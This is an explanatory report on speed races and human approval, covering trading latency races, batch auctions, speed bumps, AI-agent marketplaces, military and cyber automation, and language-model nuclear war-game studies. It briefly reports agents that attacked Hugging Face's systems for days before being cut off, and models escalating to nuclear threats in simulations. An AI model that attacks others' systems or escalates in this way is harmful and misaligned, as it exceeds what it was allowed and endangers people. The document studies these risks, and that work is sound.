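When rivals compete on reaction time, the faster one usually takes money or business from the slower one, even if both would do better by slowing down together. A firm that has people approve its agents' actions when its rivals don't therefore risks losing money or business to them. Such races can be measured precisely on stock exchanges, and a few exchanges have tried to slow them down. The evidence on AI agents is newer and much more limited.

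### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two firms sell the same service through AI agents. Each can run its agents slowly, with people approving the important steps, or fast, without that approval. If both run slowly, each earns 10. If both run fast, each earns only 7, because both pay for speed and neither gains an advantage. If one runs fast and the other slowly, the fast firm earns 12 and the slow one 5.

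Suppose each fast firm also causes accidents with an expected cost of 6. The table shows what firm A earns without accidents and under two ways of dividing their cost.

| Firm A | Firm B | A's earnings without accidents | If each firm pays for its own accidents | If each firm pays 1 of the 6 and its rival pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| fast | slow | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| slow | fast | 5 | 5 | 0 |
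| fast | fast | 7 | 1 | 1 |

If there are no accidents, A earns more by running fast whatever B does. Running fast earns A 12 instead of 10 if B runs slowly, and 7 instead of 5 if B runs fast. The same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both run fast and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both ran slowly.

If each firm pays for its own accidents, running slowly is the better choice whatever the rival does. A slow firm gets 10 instead of 6 against a slow rival, and 5 instead of 1 against a fast one. But if the rival bears most of the cost, both firms still run fast, and each ends up with 1. A fast firm does the same total damage in both cases, so whether firms slow down depends on who pays for that damage.

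A firm can have reason to slow down without bearing all the accident losses it causes. Leaving accidents aside, running fast gains each firm 2 whatever its rival does, so a firm does better by running slowly once it bears more than 2 of the 6 in losses. A tax on speed or a rule that binds both firms could also make them slow down. If customers bear the 5 instead of the rival, each firm still runs fast but now earns 6, while customers lose 10. The firms then have less reason to look for a way to slow down together.

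Knight Capital paid for most of the damage its router did in 2012 because it was left holding the shares. When many firms' programs cause a crash together, nobody can easily work out how much each firm is to blame, so each may expect to pay little.

Firms that meet repeatedly can sometimes hold back without outside help. Suppose each runs slowly as long as the other does, but runs fast forever once the other speeds up. A firm that breaks this truce gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Keeping the truce is then worthwhile if the firm thinks that, each year, the rivalry has more than a 40% chance of lasting another year. But each firm must be able to tell whether its rival is holding back.

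### Races that last ten microseconds

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that this rule creates a latency race, in which each firm spends money to be slightly faster than the others.

Suppose the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago. Every trading firm sees the jump at almost the same moment and knows that a fund holding the same shares is now worth more. A market maker's offer to sell the fund at the old price is now a bargain, so the market maker tries to cancel it before a competitor can accept it. If six equally fast firms are racing, including the market maker, it cancels in time only one time in six. It makes up for these losses by charging everyone a wider gap between its buying and selling prices.

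A firm can improve its odds by getting faster, but once the others catch up, they return to one in six and all six firms have spent money on speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that this one trade between the futures and the fund was worth about $75 million a year to the firms that won it.

Such races are hard to measure because ordinary market data record only the winner. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and, according to the NBER's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, include about 2.2 billion messages.

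Each company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person takes at least 25,000 times as long to react to a simple signal. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it first.

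A typical race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But with 537 races per company per day, the total was nearly £1,100 a day for each company, or about £107,000 for all 100. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the offers that changed hands in races but had posted only about 42%. Much of the money therefore moved from slower firms to the six fastest, particularly four of them.

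Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of the races at about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all other trading, or about £1 on a £20,000 share purchase. Investors were paying just over 3 basis points for liquidity in total, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets. This global figure is the least certain because the data came from one exchange over nine weeks.

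Budish co-wrote both the theory and the London study that measured it, so the two are not independent. But his co-authors on the study worked for financial regulators, and the exchange's message records are unusually direct evidence. Sokolov's finding that US liquidity improved when rain slowed the fastest firms supports the same conclusion.

### Collecting orders before trading

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price.

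A market maker that sees the Chicago jump then has until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. A rival with a 10-microsecond lead benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about once in 10,000 times. If the market maker fails to cancel, the other firms have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up to the fund's new value, so none of them gets a bargain by arriving first.

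Batch auctions held every tenth of a second are too fast for a person to react to, so they do not restore human control. But they could greatly reduce the disadvantage of running automatic checks. A firm that takes one millisecond to check each order against its limits would lose nearly every race in the London data. With these batch auctions, the same check would make the firm miss an auction about one time in a hundred.

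Batch auctions might also prevent some very short crashes. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that market makers would offer larger quantities if they had less to fear from faster firms, making it harder for a single order to move the price far. This fits the finding by Henrichs and colleagues that extreme price jumps tend to occur where offers are scarce. However, Budish, Cramton and Shim based their prediction on theory and described the effect as a likely side benefit.

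### Why exchanges keep selling speed

If batch auctions save investors money, an exchange that introduced them should attract investors. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) tried to explain why no large exchange has done so.

US exchanges earn very little from trading itself. The average fee in 2015 was $0.0001 per share for each side, or one cent for 100 shares. They earn much more by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. The researchers estimate that the three main exchange groups made $675 million to $790 million from these services in 2015, and perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. Traders would have little reason to pay for these services in a batch auction.

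In their model, traders can switch between exchanges at no cost, so the only exchange with batch auctions would attract their trades and could charge for the savings it offered. But other exchanges could copy it. Once two or more had batch auctions, competition would push their trading fees to zero, and they could no longer make money by selling faster access.

An exchange therefore has to weigh a temporary profit against a permanent loss. Let Π be what it would earn each year as the only exchange with batch auctions, and *R* what it earns each year from selling speed. Let *ρ* be the share of all future years' value, in today's money, that falls before rivals copy it. The exchange has no reason to change if

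$$\rho \times \Pi \le R$$

Suppose Π is $500 million, *R* is $100 million, and rivals copy the exchange after one year. If the exchange discounts future income by 5% a year, the first year is worth about 4.8% of the total, so *ρ*Π is about $24 million, well below *R*. The exchange would need a head start of about four and a half years for *ρ*Π to exceed *R*. These amounts are invented, but they show why an exchange might leave a profitable idea unused.

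An exchange that is alone in slowing down trading gains business at first, whereas a firm in the table at the start of this section loses business at once if it slows down alone. Exchanges that choose not to slow trading protect the money they all make from traders competing on speed. A marketplace for AI agents that charged for faster connections would have the same reason to keep its customers racing.

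A newcomer has no speed revenue to lose, so Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that regulators encourage one, for example by temporarily forbidding others to copy its design. By a rough calculation, one to two years might be enough. In 2019, the SEC invited proposals for new ways to trade rarely traded shares and named batch auctions as one possibility.

The record so far fits the model fairly well. The only proposal that dealt with the whole problem came from the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had a tiny market share and earned little from speed. It wanted to delay most orders while letting approved market makers change their offers immediately. Larger exchanges opposed the plan. The company that owns NYSE then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. But we can't tell from one failed proposal whether traders would have switched as readily as the model assumes.

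### Slowing down only some traders

The Chicago plan was for a speed bump, a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. A speed bump can apply to all traders or only to some, and the selective kind is the closest thing markets have to a direct test of unequal speed limits.

| Exchange | Delay | Who avoids it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | 350 microseconds | hidden orders that the exchange reprices automatically | about 2% of US trading in 2017 |
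| TSX Alpha, Canada | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random | traders who pay extra to post large enough offers | lost more than half its share, then regained part of it |
| Chicago Stock Exchange, proposed | 350 microseconds | approved market makers | withdrawn in 2018 |
| Cboe EDGA, United States, proposed | up to 4 milliseconds | anyone changing or cancelling an offer already posted | SEC refused it in 2020 |

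TSX Alpha introduced its delay on 21 September 2015. To see how it affects a large investor, suppose a pension fund wants 10,000 shares, and sellers are offering 2,000 on Alpha and 8,000 on other exchanges. The fund's software sends orders to all the exchanges at once. The others fill their orders almost immediately, but Alpha holds its order for one to three milliseconds. In that time, a fast trader who has paid to avoid the delay sees the purchases elsewhere, guesses that they come from a large buyer and withdraws its offer from Alpha. The fund's software cannot time its orders to arrive together because the delay varies randomly.

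Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found this pattern in Canadian trading data. Because Alpha changed its fees on the same day it introduced its delay, they compared it with CX-2, an exchange with almost the same fees but no delay. The two performed almost identically except when offers from traders exempt from the delay were present on Alpha. Fast traders who posted offers made over a cent more per share on Alpha than on CX-2, while slower traders did worse on Alpha.

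The researchers also found that trading became more expensive across the Canadian market. Small orders, which are safer for market makers, moved to Alpha. Market makers elsewhere were left with more of the large orders from informed traders, so they widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. But the Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) reports no evidence that Alpha's redesign changed trading costs across the market. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites both Canadian studies and describes the evidence on speed bumps as mixed. The gain to fast traders on Alpha is therefore better established than the cost to everyone else.

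Cboe, a company that runs several US exchanges, wanted a similar delay on its EDGA exchange. Incoming orders that could trade immediately would wait up to four milliseconds, while traders could change or cancel offers they had already posted without delay. Cboe said this would protect market makers from a few very fast firms, so market makers would offer better prices. According to CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020), the opponents included asset managers and Citadel Securities, a very large electronic trading firm.

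The SEC refused permission in February 2020. US law allows an exchange to treat traders differently if the difference is not unfair, and the exchange has to prove this, according to the SEC's *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020). Cboe had not shown why four milliseconds would be enough to protect a wide range of traders, though the SEC did not find that the delay would have done harm. The SEC's objection fits the Canadian evidence. Only firms that could react in less than a millisecond gained from Alpha's delay, so a delay meant to protect market makers may protect only the fastest of them.

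Even a careful regulator might struggle to predict the effects of such a delay. In *To Slow or Not?* (2017), Neil Johnson, who led the study of very short crashes described earlier, describes the core scientific problem as predicting what extreme behaviour a deliberate delay will cause among fast trading systems. He expects the same problem with driverless cars and drones.

### Can a slower exchange win customers?

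IEX runs the best-known slow exchange. Its 350-microsecond delay applies equally to all openly displayed orders, and the SEC approved it in 2016.

An equal delay preserves the faster firm's lead. A message that is 10 microseconds ahead of a rival's before a 350-microsecond delay is still 10 microseconds ahead afterwards. IEX's delay mainly helps traders who leave hidden orders whose price follows the best price on other exchanges, because it gives IEX time to update these orders before a faster trader can take them at the old price. About 80% of IEX's trading in 2017 was hidden, which suggests that customers came largely for this protection.

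Exchanges with speed bumps have attracted a small share of trading. Chen and colleagues put IEX's share of US trading at about 2% in 2017. In Canada, Alpha's share fell from just under 15% to about 4% in the week after its relaunch, then recovered to 8–9% by December 2015. Markets Media later reported average shares of about 5.4% for Alpha and 4.1% for Aequitas NEO, another such Canadian exchange. A manager at Alpha's owner told the publication that exchanges of this kind were already attracting close to as much trading as they could.

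So slower exchanges can survive, but those that exist have stayed small. Budish, Lee and Shim predicted that a slower exchange would win if it removed the whole latency race. IEX and Alpha removed only part of it, so their small size does not contradict the prediction. Alpha's new fees also affected its share. Nobody has tried removing the whole race on a major US exchange.

### Buyers that take the first offer

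Stock exchanges have a rule that rewards early arrival, but among AI agents the buyers' own habits can have the same effect. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold for competing businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

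If a buyer's agent is ten times as likely to choose the first of two offers as the second, the faster seller gets about 91% of the sales. If it is 30 times as likely, the faster seller gets about 97%. A business that had a person check each offer before sending it would lose nearly all its sales to a rival that did not, even if the checked offers were better. With these buyers, the reward for running fast would be larger than the two-firm table shows.

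This race should be easier to end than the one on stock exchanges, because the buyers lose from it too. A customer looking for a plumber loses almost nothing if the agent waits a minute to collect and compare several offers. The marketplace could also hold back all offers until a fixed time, as in a batch auction. Either change would let sellers use that minute for checking. The bias may be weaker in newer models, since the experiment used those available in 2025. But agents in the experiment did much worse as the market grew, and long lists of offers may also lead agents to settle for an early one.

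In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues forecast a wider race of this kind, which they call high-frequency negotiation. If everyone has an AI assistant that bargains over holidays, prices and appointments, people may want theirs to bargain more and more often. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants already negotiate better deals for their users. Someone with a better agent and more computing power could gain a little in each of thousands of negotiations, much as the fastest firms in London gained £2 at a time. A person who loses slightly in every negotiation might never notice.

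### How people behave when they fall behind

The two-firm table assumes that firms calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually choose. Participants faced the same kind of choice between speed and safety, although the experiment was about the race to develop AI, not how fast AI systems act.

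Participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, someone who always chose Unsafe would be two and a half steps ahead of someone who always chose Safe. The game then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Every Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

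Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, so the data did not support the researchers' prediction that people facing a higher risk would play more safely. The data also did not support their prediction that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

These players often chose Unsafe even though they bore their own risk, which is a reason for caution about the table's result that firms hold back once they pay for their own accidents. However, the setback could hit only players who won or tied the race. A player far behind had little to lose by taking risks, just as a firm close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a large fine.

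Among the other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people, the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, so a lead did not make that player more careful. The researchers looked for these patterns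 after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

If players copy their rivals, one side's restraint may be worth more than the two-firm table implies. In the table, running fast is best whatever the other firm does, so one firm slowing down does not change its rival's best choice. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had played it. But they could see their rival's last move, whereas a firm usually cannot see how carefully its rival supervises its agents.

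## Does the same race arise in war and cyber defence?

Armed forces face a choice similar to the one in the two-firm table. A defence that waits for a person to approve every shot can fail against a fast attack, so a country whose rivals automate their weapons has a reason to do the same. The argument for automation is strong for shooting down missiles at short range, and navies acted on it decades ago. It gets weaker as a machine's actions reach further, because two automated forces could escalate against each other and nobody could halt both.

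### Attacks that leave no time to ask

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. The crew of a US warship can set its defences to detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

Suppose a missile comes over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship, and the ship's interceptor needs 10 seconds to launch and reach it. At 300 metres a second the missile takes 100 seconds to arrive, so the crew have 90 seconds to approve the shot. If one officer needs 10 seconds for each approval, the ship can deal with nine such missiles arriving together. At 900 metres a second the officer has about 23 seconds, enough for two. More officers would help against a large salvo, but not against the faster missile if radar first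 picked it up 10 kilometres away, because the crew would have about one second to decide. These figures are invented, but they show why a navy would want the automatic mode.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the forces receive it. It exempts from this review systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" under an operator's supervision. The exemption applies only to systems that target objects, such as missiles, rather than people.

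The same directive requires that all such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. CNAS (2023), the think tank where Scharre works, noted that the 2023 revision left the quoted wording unchanged. Scharre points out that keeping humans in the loop is not official policy, although senior US officers often talk of it. A captain who switches on the automatic mode has arguably already exercised appropriate judgement about everything the system then shoots at.

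That judgement can be wrong. Scharre mentions a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. They show that people in charge of a fast defensive system can still fail to stop it from firing on their own side, but not how often this happens. Scharre also says that armed forces have rarely used automatic modes in combat, so a small number of accidents is not very reassuring.

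Some friendly fire is to be expected from any defence that has to act on weak information. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the extra harm that waiting would cause if it is, and *W* the harm of acting if it is false. Acting at once does less harm on average when

$$p \times D > (1-p) \times W$$

Suppose a ship carries 300 people, an unidentified aircraft carries two, and waiting during a real attack would certainly lose the ship and everyone aboard. Firing then saves lives on average once the chance of an attack exceeds 2 in 302, or about 0.7%. But if the ship's crew fired whenever the chance was just above that threshold, more than 99% of the aircraft they fired at would be harmless. A better way to identify friendly aircraft would save many of the people in them without slowing the defence.

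### What US officials now say about speed

The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, made a much broader case for speed in its January AI strategy. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his commanders that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He also told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

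Most of this memo is about how quickly the department adopts AI, not how quickly weapons react. For example, Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. The need to respond to a missile that arrives in 33 seconds doesn't justify that deadline. One of the memo's projects does involve both kinds of speed. It will develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

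Hegseth wants "blockers" removed in several areas, including testing and certification, and he gives a board that meets monthly the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The 2023 directive calls for rigorous tests against opponents who adapt. If the model inside a system changes every few months, its operators may enter a crisis with a version that nobody has tested in one. The owner of a trading agent that retrains every month has the same problem.

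The department's targeting doctrine has moved in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision that officials approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine predicts a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also states that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems.

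A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply can be consistent with the doctrine, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

The rule on autonomous weapons may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department in June to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. No new version seems to have been publicly reported by early October.

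On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply the forces with robotic systems. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier, he had signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay when considering the use of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo speeds up the approval of equipment but does not change the rules for using it.

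Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, worried about pressure from rivals and asked what the United States should do if an opponent's machines make bad decisions but make them faster, a question Scharre likes to quote. The answer depends on whether fast, bad decisions beat slow, good ones, as they plainly did in London's trading races. A trading firm learns within a second whether it won, but Scharre says that armed forces rarely know what works until they fight a war, so in peacetime they may race against an advantage that doesn't exist.

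The war in Ukraine gives only limited support to the idea that people are too slow for modern combat. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties there, The Straits Times reported, but Scharre said in late 2025 that people still controlled most of them remotely. He also disputes that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, because AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks they are competing over who learns to use it well.

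### A flash crash with weapons

Scharre's main fear is a "flash war", in which each side's machines respond to the other's and fighting escalates the way prices fell in the flash crash. He expects the small area in which machines already fight by themselves to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones on both sides respond to each other along a whole front. Commanders could change the swarms' general instructions but could not step in during an exchange.

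Markets have circuit breakers, but Scharre sees no good equivalent in war. An exchange can halt every program trading on it at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards. Two governments can each order their own forces to stop, but whichever stops first is exposed until the other follows, and neither can undo a strike that has already hit.

Damage from war can also be harder to reverse than market losses. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025) use the flash crash as a precedent and put its cost at about $1 trillion. But most share prices recovered within half an hour, so much of that loss was temporary. A flash war could end just as quickly and leave permanent losses.

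Automated weapons need not escalate a conflict, however. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile gives the other side's machines little to respond to, because it destroys only the missile. A system that automatically strikes the launcher gives them an attack to respond to. Suppose a skirmish begins with 10 strikes. If each strike provokes an average of 0.8 strikes in return, the fighting dies out after about 50 strikes in total. If each provokes 1.2, the tenth round of replies alone has about 62 strikes. A country can therefore automate its close defences without automating its counterattacks, and the exemption in the US directive roughly follows this distinction.

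Scharre's argument rests on analogy, and nobody has yet recorded a flash war. Physical limits also slow war down, since drones have to fly to their targets and armies run out of them. But designers cannot easily test for this kind of escalation, because no army will share the software that controls its drones with an opponent. Trading firms, by contrast, can rehearse a halt together when an exchange asks them to.

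### How two precautions can look like an attack

Two automated systems could also escalate before anyone fires. In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala describes a loop in which one country's AI predicts that a rival will probably attack and orders a defensive posture. The rival's AI classifies this posture as preparation for an attack and responds, which the first AI treats as confirmation of its forecast.

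Suppose each side's system starts with a 1% estimate that the other side is about to attack. It puts the chance of a visible step, such as raising the alert level or moving launchers, at 100% for a country planning an attack and 25% for a peaceful one. Each step it detects then multiplies its estimated odds of an attack by four.

| Steps seen from the other side | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|
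| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | about 4% |
| 2 | about 14% |
| 3 | about 39% |
| 4 | about 72% |

A false radar reading could lead one side to take the first step. If each side then answers every step with one of its own, both systems estimate the chance of war at 72% after eight steps in total, even though neither government has planned anything.

The systems go wrong by treating a reaction as new evidence that the other side plans to attack. A peaceful country that sees its rival move launchers will nearly always do something in response, so its response is almost no evidence of whether it plans to attack. An analyst might ask whether the other side was only responding to the last move. Programmers could build that question into the software, but the software would need data on which of its own side's movements the other side had seen.

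The faster each step is, the more steps happen before anyone questions them. At ten seconds a step, the eight steps take 80 seconds. If each step needs a meeting and takes six hours, they take two days, long enough for the two governments to talk. Moving launchers takes hours anyway, but computers can change alert levels, jamming and network defences almost at once.

Marwala therefore wants deliberate friction in diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command, including limits on how far models can update themselves without human oversight. If the systems in the example could raise their estimates only once an hour, the rise to 72% would take several hours. He accepts that friction has drawbacks, and notes that even a three-second delay in reaching a distant data centre can be critical against hypersonic missiles. His essay includes no data on how real warning systems behave.

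### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of opposing nuclear powers in a series of crises. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study has not been peer-reviewed.

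Accounts of the headline result differ. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), published by Payne's university, King's College London, reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Belshaw, in *It's so over*, quotes Payne's own summary that almost all games reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and that three quarters reached threats to use strategic ones. A threat is a much smaller step than a strike, so anyone quoting the 95% should say whether it counts threats or strikes.

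An anonymous summary on AI Catalog gives the number of games as 21, in which case 95% would be 20 of them. Only three models played, so these 20 results are not independent. All three were well behind the best models available by October 2026, and newer ones might play differently in either direction.

The study tests which moves models choose, and such studies seldom test speed. The closest result is in the same summary, which reports that GPT-5.2 played cautiously until it faced a deadline. But that deadline was part of the game's scenario, so the result doesn't show what happens when machines act faster than their commanders can follow. An experiment on speed would vary how long people had to review each move, then count how often they stopped an escalation.

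Earlier work also focused on choices. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in war games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of evaluation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Payne doesn't expect such models to control weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about the models that armed forces already use to advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation. Speed matters here because a leader with five minutes to decide has little time to question the advice. The leader would still make the decision, but automation bias could give the model most of the influence.

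### Cyber defence

Machines can act faster in computer networks than on a battlefield, because nothing has to fly or drive anywhere. Scharre expects AI to be adopted fastest, and most dangerously, in cyberwarfare. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement, but it does not cover cyber capabilities.

The attacks described earlier ran at very different speeds. The one CrowdStrike documented spread to another machine in 27 seconds, while the agents at Hugging Face took hours over each stage and were not cut off until the third day. OpenAI's new procedure allows an hour before a pause, which would be short enough for an attack like the one at Hugging Face but is 133 times as long as the CrowdStrike attack took to spread.

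When Scharre spoke in 2025, people still had to redesign malware each time defenders adapted to it. He gave the example of Conficker, a worm whose creators released one variant after another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adapted by themselves, which shortens the break defenders used to get between versions of an attack.

Automatic defence is easy to justify when it acts only on the defender's own network. Suppose disconnecting a computer by mistake costs $1,000 in lost work, and waiting for approval during a real attack costs $100,000 in stolen data. By the earlier formula, software should disconnect the computer once the chance of an attack passes about 1%.

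Striking back is different, because the defender may not know who is attacking. Even OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. A program that automatically attacked the source could have damaged OpenAI's systems, or those of a third party whose computers the agents had passed through. If this happened between two hostile states, the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

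Boulanin and colleagues describe how learning agents could come to escalate by themselves. An attacking agent might learn that more aggressive methods get it further into a network, while the defending agent learns that disrupting the attacker works better than blocking it. Each then has a reason to go further. This scenario is hypothetical and has no experiment behind it. The essay also received funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues, so the two warnings are not entirely independent. The remedy is fairly simple. An organisation can let its defensive agents isolate and block at full speed but require approval before they touch anyone else's computers.

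### Where waiting is cheap

| Decision | Cost of waiting if the attack is real | Cost of acting if the alarm is false | Case for acting without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile close to a ship | the ship and its crew | possibly a friendly aircraft | strong |
| Disconnect an infected computer | more stolen data each minute | some lost work | strong |
| Strike the apparent source of an attack | further attacks from that source | an attack on someone who may be innocent | weak |
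| Launch nuclear weapons on a warning | perhaps some of the weapons | nuclear war | very weak |

In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five missiles. His orders were to report the attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, decided that the system was wrong, and did not report the attack as genuine. Petrov relied on knowledge that was not in the data on his screen, and he needed a little time to reason from it. Scharre asks whether an AI in his place would have done the same.

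Waiting does little harm here if a country can still retaliate after a first strike, for example from submarines at sea. Suppose launching on a false warning would do 1,000 times as much harm as waiting would do in a real attack. By the formula, a government should then launch at once only if it is more than 99.9% sure the attack is real, and no warning system can provide that certainty. If a system gave a false alarm every ten years and a real attack came once in a thousand years, about 99% of its alarms would be false.

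Nobody could check those rates properly either. Developers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but Scharre notes that there are no real surprise nuclear attacks on which to test a warning system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. KGB officers were judged by how much they reported, so they fed it worthless information. VRYAN was slow and relied on reports from human agents, but the extra time did not lead to those reports being corrected. Extra time helps only someone willing to doubt the warning, as Petrov was.

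The case for waiting is weaker for a country whose few nuclear weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground. A missile takes about five minutes to fly from Islamabad to Delhi, and a government that expects to lose its weapons in that time has reason to decide quickly. It can gain more time by hiding, moving or protecting the weapons than by automating the decision. That costs money, but it also lets the government misjudge an alarm without starting a war.

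## What happens when countries set different speed limits, and could a common one hold?

A country that slows or taxes fast trading on its own usually loses business or gets worse prices. The size of the loss depends mostly on whom the rule covers. Taxes that apply to a company's shares wherever the buyer lives have lasted, and Britain's is more than three centuries old. Traders have easily escaped taxes that covered only a country's own firms by trading abroad. If every country had the same limit, nobody could escape it by moving, but governments would have to check the speed of systems whose owners want to keep them secret.

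### Canada charges for messages

IIROC, the body that supervises Canadian share trading, used to recover its costs by charging only for completed trades. On 1 April 2012 it also began charging for every order, change and cancellation, because its computers had to process them all. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, put the new fee at about $0.00022 per message in its first month.

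The researchers identified 94 traders that sent very large numbers of messages for each trade, many of them probably market makers' programs. The average one sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. Even so, message traffic fell by about 30% between March and April. The researchers think firms cut back because they could not predict their bills. IIROC was dividing its costs among everyone who sent messages, so a firm could end up paying the share of others that left.

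Market makers that update their offers less often to save on fees lose more money on out-of-date ones, so they set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. That gap widened by 9%, and large investors paid more to trade immediately. Small investors did not, but they earned less on the offers they posted themselves. In another version of the study, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2012), the gap widened by 13% and small investors also paid more. Trading costs fairly clearly rose, but it is less clear who bore them.

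The study mainly compares one month before the change with one month after. The researchers had no comparable US data, though a chart of US message traffic showed no notable fall that April. The fee made programs act less often but left the fastest firm as far ahead of the others as before.

### Taxing the firm or the share

A transaction tax falls most heavily on people who trade most often, even though it does not limit speed directly. In August 2012 France began charging 0.2% on purchases of shares in French companies worth at least €1 billion, but high-frequency traders owe almost nothing because only buyers who still hold the shares at the end of the day pay the tax.

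Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that high-frequency traders still cut their activity by 35%, because they had fewer people to trade with and wider spreads to pay. Trading as a whole fell by about 10%. It barely changed in the most active shares, but in the others it fell by 20% and liquidity clearly got worse.

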